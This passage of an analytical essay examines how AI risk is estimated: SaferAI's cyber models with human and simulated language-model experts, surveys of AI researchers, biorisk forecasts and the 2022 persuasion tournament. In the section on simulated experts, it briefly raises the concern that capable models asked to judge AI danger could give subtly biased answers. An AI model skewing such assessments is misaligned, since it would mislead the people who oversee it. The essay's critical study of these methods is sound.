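
The table sorts the main inputs of the nine models into those that somebody measured, those that somebody judged, and structural assumptions.

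| Input | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenarios to include | SaferAI, with four cybersecurity experts | Structural |
| Every stage must succeed, and none can partly succeed | SaferAI | Structural |
| Attackers have full use of the AI, and defenders do not adapt | SaferAI | Structural |
| Baseline values | Records of past attacks, case studies and an expert's review | Partly measured, partly judged |
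| AI systems' test scores | Published results | Measured |
| Difficulty of Cybench tasks | Time taken by the fastest human team | Measured |
| Difficulty of BountyBench tasks | A language model's rankings, partly checked by an expert | Judged |
| Which test represents which factor | SaferAI | Structural |
| Uplift at each level of difficulty | Nine experts for one scenario, simulated experts for the other eight | Judged |
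| Shape of the distributions, and equal weight for each expert | SaferAI | Structural |

The records behind the baseline are incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Murray and colleagues also found that sources often gave widely different values for the same statistic. The baseline depends partly on expert judgment too, since the team usually adopted a different value when the reviewing expert suggested one.

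The test scores are the only firm measurements of AI in the models, and they affect the result only through someone's judgment of what a score means for real attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the scores to real attacks. The tests also do not cover the main skill in the phishing scenario. That scenario had the largest uplift from the AI of the time, mainly because AI could write convincing personal messages, but both tests consist of technical security tasks.

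AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team deliberately left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert gave about 50 sets of answers, discussed their reasons with the others in a workshop, and then answered again.

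The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. With only nine experts, one unusual set of answers can noticeably change the average.

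Nine models need thousands of estimates, so for the other eight scenarios the team used five simulated experts. Each was a copy of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as a specialist with a particular background. The team also ran them on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower.

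Multiplying the inputs makes gaps between people's estimates larger. If one person's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another's, the first person's total is an eighth of the second's. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth, so matching the humans would not have shown that the simulated experts were accurate. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. They may have found the right answer, but all five came from the same model and may have been repeating one opinion.

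Jackson and colleagues, reporting on the 2026 workshop of 22 experts mentioned earlier, add that asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is somewhat circular. As models become more capable, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Many participants still wanted to test the idea, since few people know both AI and the relevant field well. That seems reasonable where people can later check the estimates against real outcomes, but few such outcomes exist for the most serious risks.

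In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models implied that the AI of the time made attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the drop came from the way the models calculate an average. For quantities, the formula is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

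Suppose the baseline number of attacks has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 21, which gives an average of 5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will help the attackers raises the most likely value to 3 but narrows the range to between 1 and 5, so the average falls to 3. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way, so the estimated risk could fall even when an expert expected it to rise.

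### How uncertain the results are

Murray and colleagues examined the spread of the results in three ways. In nearly every scenario, the range of possible damage widened as the assumed AI became more capable. It should widen, because the most capable AI in the models did not yet exist and the experts had to imagine it.

They then calculated how much each of the four factors contributed to the spread, using a measure called Borgonovo's delta:

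δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ].

Here f(y) is the distribution of total damage, and f(y | Xᵢ) is the distribution when factor i has a known value. A delta of zero means learning the factor's value would not change the distribution. Unlike Sobol indices, which are based only on variance, delta reflects the whole distribution, including rare extreme results.

The four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not help much. If four independent factors are each uncertain by a multiple of 3, their product is uncertain by a multiple of 9. Knowing one factor exactly would reduce that only to 6.7.

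Finally, they compared the human and simulated experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. The humans gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the AI became more capable. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, and their ranges were narrowest for the AI available at the time. If the same is true in the other eight scenarios, those models probably understate the chance of very large losses.

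These calculations describe the uncertainty within each risk model, as judged by the people or language models answering the questions. They leave out the choice of whom to ask, which can change the estimated increase in risk more than tenfold. More test scores could not settle the disagreement between the two groups, because both saw the same tests and drew different conclusions. On this evidence, the estimates depend mostly on assumptions rather than data.

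Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. But even some of the comparisons look doubtful, because the problem with averages affects scenarios with lopsided baselines most, so it can change which scenario appears to get the largest uplift.

### A study of epidemic risk

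The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, used a simpler design for epidemics. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters directly for the total risk, meaning the probability that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that risk would change under various conditions. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, summarises the answers.

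| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| As in the row above, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were AI companies' protections against misuse and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the two together would remove about 90% of the risk AI had added.

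The condition in the second row had already been met. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists in April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

Someone who gave both figures, and stood by them, would have to accept that the risk was really 1.5%. They would also have to give the milestone a limited chance, here 20% at most, as with the tournament's figures for AGI. But a person who learns that AI has passed a test may decide that the test was a poor sign of danger, because they had imagined the milestone happening in a more advanced world than it did.

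A later survey gives some support for this. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a similar question after AI had reached the milestone (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median estimate was still 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The comparison is rough, because most of the respondents were different and some may not have heard about the milestone, but it shows no sign of a fivefold increase.

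The survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit organisation that tests AI on biological tasks. For eight weeks, 153 novices tried to complete basic laboratory procedures. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Before seeing the results, the median respondent predicted that 12% of the first group and 27% of the second would complete all three main tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them.

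Those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out that AI doubled the success rate. But the trial is evidence against the much larger effect some respondents had expected.

Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial in 2026 came out differently. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

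Very different laboratory results would therefore move the median by a factor of about four. Before the trial, the middle half of the respondents' estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Not all of those estimates were equally defensible, and the range narrowed considerably once people had seen the results and each other's forecasts. But it would have to fall below a factor of about four before the choice of respondent mattered less than the outcome of the trial.

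GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which converts tests of AI into estimates of risk, charts the author's range beside those of six experts and five superforecasters. Readers can see how much the estimate depends on whose judgment they accept, which a single median would have hidden.

### Faults that these models share

Jackson and colleagues describe several problems that affect nearly all models of this kind. One, a form of the common-cause problem, is that most models treat all their parameters as independent. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so 10 parameters make 45 pairs. Assuming independence is rarely justified for AI, because a system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others too.

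Suppose it is equally likely that AI leaves each of the four factors in the cyber models unchanged or triples it. The average multiple for each factor is 2. If the factors are independent, the average increase in total damage is 2⁴, or 16 times. If AI either triples all four or changes none of them, the average is

½ × 3⁴ + ½ × 1 = 41.

SaferAI's models partly account for this, since the experts judged each stage assuming the previous one had succeeded. But the experts were not asked whether, for example, having more attackers would be associated with greater damage per attack.

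Adding those relationships would require still more judgments. The workshop participants doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data are scarce, because it can give a false sense of accuracy. Adding stages can magnify small, consistent errors. If an expert overestimates each stage by 5%, a model with 14 stages will overestimate the chance of success by a factor of two, while a model with four stages will be about 22% too high.

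No team can model every way AI might cause harm, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current totals are lower bounds. As with Carlsmith's product of probabilities, that holds only if the included estimates are not too high. SaferAI's models leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the total. They also assume that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders do not respond, which raises it. As with the reactor study, nobody can say which errors are larger.

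All of this matters more because there are no outcomes to check the models against. Insurers can compare a model of floods with later floods, but the worst harms from AI have not happened, and the models are built to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues propose testing individual parts of a model instead, for example with trials that measure how much AI helps novices. Active Site's trial shows why this is worth doing. It tested one step in a long chain, and the median forecast for the group with AI was five times too high.

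Even a well-tested model goes out of date. In SaferAI's models, the state of the art is AI from October 2025, and ransomware groups change their methods from year to year. Workshop participants wanted modellers to list their assumptions with the evidence for each, and to revise a model when that evidence changes rather than on a fixed date.

### When a ranking is more reliable than the number

Jackson and colleagues recommend building ensembles, which are sets of models with different structures or inputs, as weather forecasters do. If the models agree, their shared answer deserves more confidence, and if not, modellers can find out which assumption causes the difference. But agreement is weaker evidence when the models share inputs, as with Kokotajlo's three forecasting methods. Five cyber models that all used the same simulated experts would probably agree for that reason alone.

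They also argue that models with very different totals can still rank measures the same way, and that this may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. In the cyber calculation, suppose one measure halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and another reduces the damage from each success by 30%. With yearly damage of $10 million, the first saves $5 million and the second $3 million. If there are ten times as many attackers as assumed, the savings are $50 million and $30 million. The first measure is still better, because the number of attackers multiplies both savings by the same factor.

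That no longer works when the measures apply to different kinds of attack. If the second measure reduces the damage from some other attack, it is the better choice when that attack causes more than about $17 million of damage a year. If the model puts that damage at $10 million, an underestimate by a factor of two would reverse the ranking, and these models could easily be wrong by more than that.

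The estimated effects of the measures can also be wrong. The epidemic study found that safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk. This depends on the experts being right about how well screening and protections against misuse would work, which the study did not test. The 90% figure would be the same whether the baseline were 0.3% or 0.03%, provided the other figures changed in proportion.

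Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest different standards for different uses. Someone choosing which safeguard to work on first may need only a rough ranking, or a lower bound on each risk. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get from a model that covers only some of the dangers. A ranking is also not enough to decide whether even the best safeguard is worth its cost, because that depends on how large the risk is without it.

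## Checking an expert survey

The organisers of an expert survey ask people for the total risk directly instead of building a model. The headline figure is usually the median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. It summarises one group's answers to one question at one time. Treating it as the risk itself requires assumptions about who answered, how the organisers worded the question and combined the answers, and what the respondents assumed about the future.

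The best-known survey on AI risk comes from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group emailed everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so the median does not describe a consensus.

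This version of the question had 1,321 answers, enough to estimate the mean to within about 1.2 points either way if chance in who replied is the only source of error. Ten times as many answers would reduce that margin to 0.4 points, but it is a margin on the respondents' average opinion, not on the risk itself.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the previous round, in the summer of 2022, and this one. The researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median risk stayed at 5%. Perhaps the researchers thought that faster progress had no bearing on the danger. Or 5% may be a convenient round number for people who are unsure, in which case the median can stay the same while opinions change. On a related question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the mean fell from 14% to 9% while the median did not change.

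AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still described the results as coming soon. The 2023 figures are best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

### Who answered

About half of the respondents to one version of the question gave a probability of at least 10%, but 85% of the researchers invited did not reply. If we assume nothing about them, Manski's formula for missing data gives a range of 8% to 93% for the share of all those invited who would have said the same. To narrow that range, we have to assume that the people who replied resemble those who did not.

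Critics suspect that the survey overrepresents researchers who worry about AI, because they have more reason to fill it in. Grace, who led the survey, has some good evidence against this. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents were paid $50 to take part. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

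The most convincing check is to look at respondents with little interest in the topic. Those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the headline figure was not the result of surveying too many people who were already interested and worried. Other differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't are harder to rule out.

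A different choice of group can change the answer much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a nearly identical question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the band from 40 to 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, and ticked a band instead of typing a number, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from who was asked. Still, a headline that said only "survey finds 50% risk" would leave out that the respondents were an event audience, not researchers.

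It is also unclear who counts as an expert on this question. AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but forecasting a catastrophe also involves politics, economics and military matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure even to the core concepts of AI safety. Surveying only people who have studied the risk would partly measure the beliefs that drew them to the subject, because people who already think the danger is large are more likely to study it. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought about the subject a lot gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. A survey taken at a single time can't separate the effect of studying the risk from the effect of who chooses to study it.

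### How the organisers put the question

Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question about extinction. Nearly everyone also answered a more general question by dividing 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
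| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| Outcome is extremely bad, assuming machines can do every task better than people | 5% | 9% |

The mean in the third row should not be higher than the mean in the first. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to picture.

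The fourth row, by contrast, is surprisingly low, with a mean little more than half that of the first row. We would expect it to be higher, because "extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or disempowerment and the question assumes that the machines exist. People may have given the worst outcome less probability because they also had to assign some to good outcomes.

Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to wording. The same researchers who gave a date of 2047 for machines that can do every *task* gave 2116 for machines that can do every *occupation*, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability after a given number of years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away by the first method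 and 34 years away by the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two methods equal weight. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the equal weighting is an assumption too.

titotal quotes a survey of 912 American college graduates, carried out alongside the 2022 tournament, that found a far larger effect. When the organisers asked for percentages, the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

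| Risk by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second method lowered the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. The lightning example brings very small numbers to mind, while a request for a percentage brings to mind whole numbers between 1 and 99, so either method could be misleading. People may also choose 5% out of modesty. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next fifty years, so he says 5%, although the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

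The "1 in X" format also has problems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. The follow-up also changed both the format and the use of examples, so its results can't show which mattered more. A better experiment would use four groups to test each format with and without examples, and the examples would include common events as well as rare ones.

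Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to write a tiny number. The people who had thought most about the subject should also have come across examples of rare events. If such examples lowered estimates so much, these people would have given lower answers, but they did not.

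These are fair points about researchers, and they make a 600,000-fold error in the 5% figure unlikely, but they don't rule out a tenfold or hundredfold error, which would still matter a great deal. It is safe to say that the graduates' estimate depends mostly on how they were asked, because no news about AI that they could plausibly have read would have changed it by a factor of 600,000.

### A predicted vote is not a probability

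A carefully worded question can still lead to a misleading headline if the report misdescribes the answers. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute behind the 2022 tournament launched in June 2025. LEAP sends a monthly survey to more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies.

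One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. No official statistic could show which scenario came true, so the organisers asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, but the panel's first report said that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress.

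The share of the panel that an expert expects to vote for the rapid scenario can differ from the probability the expert gives to that scenario winning the vote. Suppose one expert is certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that exactly 23% of the panel will vote for the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, but the first expert gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it a 23% chance.

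After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It also clarified that the chosen scenario only has to be the closest of the three, so some of its details could turn out wrong. The data stayed the same, but the new wording no longer supported the most quotable claim.

### How the organisers pooled the answers

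Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds is 0.47%. An organiser could publish any of the three as the experts' view. The next table shows how each changes when one expert gives a different answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 1% | 0.47% |
| The lowest answer is 0.000001% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.12% |
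| The highest answer is 90% | 19.2% | 1% | 0.86% |
| The middle answer is 4% | 7.8% | 4% | 0.62% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, which makes up 83% of the total here. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are, so it would stay at 1% even if two of the five experts were nearly certain of disaster. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. These differences matter most when opinions are widely spread. titotal describes a survey of AI experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

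The best average to use depends on why the experts disagree. If we think one of the five is right but have no idea which, the mean gives the correct betting price, as with the two urns discussed earlier. If all five have seen the same evidence and made random errors in judging it, the median or the geometric mean is more sensible. A survey rarely shows which of these is closer to the truth, so a careful report would give more than one average or, better still, the whole distribution.

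Pooling forecasts does help on ordinary questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at the tournament questions that now have answers. The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but no more accurate than extending past trends.

Averaging estimates does not remove an error that everyone shares. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that people tend to overestimate rare events, and that their habit of avoiding extreme probabilities can carry over into pooled estimates. People also copy one another. In a hypothetical example from titotal, a prominent thinker guesses 5% in a report on a new danger, others start from that number or defer to it, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position.

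A formula shows how much this matters. If n people make errors of similar size, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, then their average is about as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,778 researchers in the AI Impacts survey would be worth about 10 independent ones. A hundred researchers would be worth 9. The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and nobody can measure the real one until we know the right answer.

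### When adding experts makes the average worse

Averaging can fail even when people's errors are independent. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, analyzed a large set of expert forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The errors in the experts' single best guesses were very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors were much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

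The average of a hundred independent guesses is typically ten times as accurate as one guess if the errors follow a bell curve. But if the errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a very fat-tailed curve, the average is no more accurate than one guess, because occasionally one error is so large that it outweighs all the others. Cooke reports that adding experts to a panel, or making it more diverse, makes the average of single guesses worse.

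In the AI Impacts survey, some respondents thought a milestone would never happen, and the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years. Among the 1,714 respondents who forecast when machines could do every task, a single "never" would raise the ordinary average by about 58,000 years. Grace and colleagues avoided this by turning each person's answers into a probability distribution and averaging the distributions.

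Cooke also recommends this. When experts give distributions instead of single guesses, adding experts and making the panel more diverse both improve its accuracy. The warning applies most directly to quantities with no upper limit, such as dates, or the numbers of attackers in SaferAI's models. It applies less to a probability, which can't exceed 100%, so the average of many answers settles as a survey grows, although it may settle on the wrong number.

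### Weighting experts by their performance

Cooke also found that weighting experts by their measured performance improves the results further. In the best-known method for doing this, which is named after him, an analyst mixes the real questions with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

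The analyst then scores each expert on calibration, which is how closely the ranges match the outcomes, and on how narrow the ranges are. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the true values. An expert whose ranges miss 10 of the 20, with 5 true values above the range and 5 below, would get a calibration score of around 0.0001, where 1 is perfect. Narrowness matters because an expert can be well calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can have a weight of zero.

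This works well when the test questions resemble the real one. An engineer who gives good estimates of how fast one kind of pipe corrodes will probably do well on another kind. An analyst has no such test questions for human extinction by 2100. The nearest substitutes are questions about AI over the next year or two, or about rare political events, and the choice between them could change which expert scores best.

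Suppose one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%. If an analyst weights them by their accuracy on test questions about AI progress, the first expert might get 90% of the weight, for a pooled estimate of 9%. If the questions are about wars and elections instead, the second expert might get 90%, for an estimate of 1.1%. Both sets of weights would come from real data, but the estimate would depend mostly on which questions the analyst thought were relevant.

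### What the respondents supposed

A single probability of catastrophe combines a respondent's view of how fast AI will develop with their view of how dangerous it would then be. LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, separated the two by asking for conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI (again, more than 10% of humanity dead within five years).

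| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. With rapid progress, the risk is more than twelve times higher for 2030 and five times higher for 2050 and 2100.

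To get the overall risk, we multiply the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability and add the results, as in the earlier formula that allows for a flawed argument.

In February 2026 the panel's median expert gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 20%, the moderate one 50% and the slow one 24%. The next table uses weights close to these and two alternatives, along with three values for the risk under moderate progress.

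| Weight on slow, moderate and rapid | Moderate risk is 2% | Moderate risk is 5% | Moderate risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 25%, 55%, 20% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.6% |

The same conditional forecasts can give an overall risk of 2.8% or 9.6%, depending on how likely each scenario is judged to be. Someone convinced by the AI Futures Project's November forecast would probably put far more than 20% on rapid progress, which would move them towards the bottom row even if their view of how dangerous AI is stayed the same. New evidence about the speed of progress arrives every month, and by the end of 2030 we will know roughly which scenario happened. But this evidence can only move the overall figure between 2% and 10%, and both of those limits are themselves judgments.

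Medians combine only roughly, as three imaginary experts show.

| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Second | 2% | 3% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Third | 5% | 40% | 60% | 26% |

The medians of the first three columns are 2%, 10% and 20%, which combine to give an overall risk of 3.6%. But the median of the experts' own overall figures is 2.2%. To avoid this problem, an organiser should calculate each person's overall figure first and then take the median.

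The fivefold gap also doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 80%. Experts imagining rapid progress may also have imagined fiercer competition between companies or weaker laws, which slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily change. Speed itself may still add danger, because experts who wrote about their reasoning said that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

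Respondents also had to assume what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of it to AI. Some experts wrote that AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two experts could therefore expect the same wars and epidemics but give different probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI.

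### Disagreement about speed and disagreement about effects

Conditional forecasts can also show what experts disagree about. If two experts give the same risk for each scenario but different chances of rapid progress, they should debate how fast AI will progress. They should debate its effects if they agree about the speed but give different risks within each scenario. In the table of imaginary experts, the first and third disagree about both.

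Analysts can split the variance of a group's forecasts into four parts. Two come from disagreement between people about which scenario will happen and what would follow in each. The other two come from each person's own uncertainty about the same two questions. Researchers who surveyed economists and AI specialists between October 2025 and February 2026 split the variance this way for forecasts of economic growth in 2050, combining the slow and moderate scenarios.

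| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 69% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 26% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Almost all of the disagreement was about how AI would affect growth rather than how fast AI would develop. Even if everyone had agreed on the chance of rapid progress, their forecasts would have differed nearly as much.

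The split may well be different for catastrophe. The median forecast for growth in 2050 was 2.4% a year with slow progress and 4% with rapid progress, so even large disagreements about the scenario had a limited effect on the answer. LEAP's figures for catastrophe differ by a factor of five, so beliefs about speed could affect the answer more. Organisers could find out by asking the same people for the probability of each scenario and the risk within it, and publishing the individual answers alongside the medians.

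## Comparing superforecasters with specialists

Surveys give respondents little chance to argue about their estimates. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the figures of 0.38% and 3%, gave superforecasters and specialists four months to change each other's minds and offered prizes for good arguments. If the groups had disagreed only because some people had missed a fact or an argument, the gap should have closed.

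### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, apparently 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. (Hadshar reverses these numbers, but also counts answers from 88 superforecasters on AI.) The economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes its four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their answers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

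Neither group was a random sample. About 500 people applied for the specialists' places. Many heard about the tournament through the organisers' contacts, and some had links to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority. This may have raised the specialists' estimates. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried specialists were too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong to worry. Those absences would have made the gap between the groups' estimates look smaller.

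The table gives the final medians for risks from AI.

| Risk from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
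| Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |

The two groups disagreed much more about 2030 than about 2100, at least in relative terms. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the middle half of the AI specialists' answers for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. At least a quarter of the specialists therefore gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

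Specialists and superforecasters gave similar estimates when they could start from the same physical evidence. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. For nuclear war, where the historical record is much less helpful, nuclear specialists gave about 0.5%, seven or eight times the superforecasters' 0.07%.

### Four months of argument

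The AI specialists' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the specialists lowered their estimate, while the superforecasters moved further away from them. The specialists' median was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and about eight times at the end.

Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this change. The change is statistically significant in a test that treats the forecasts as independent, but participants had been discussing them for months. News about AI safety may also have reassured the specialists, and many more specialists than superforecasters dropped out. In the journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

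Some of the debates were poor and unproductive. Karger recalls specialists who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other debates, participants changed their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

The journal article suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, especially on long-run questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. It reports that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern is consistent with that explanation, but also with a sincere belief that the danger is decades away. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, which is harder to explain as a sincere view about AI.

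### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

For questions with early deadlines, the organisers set money aside to reward accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe the basic version in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser recruits people with good track records, divides them into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

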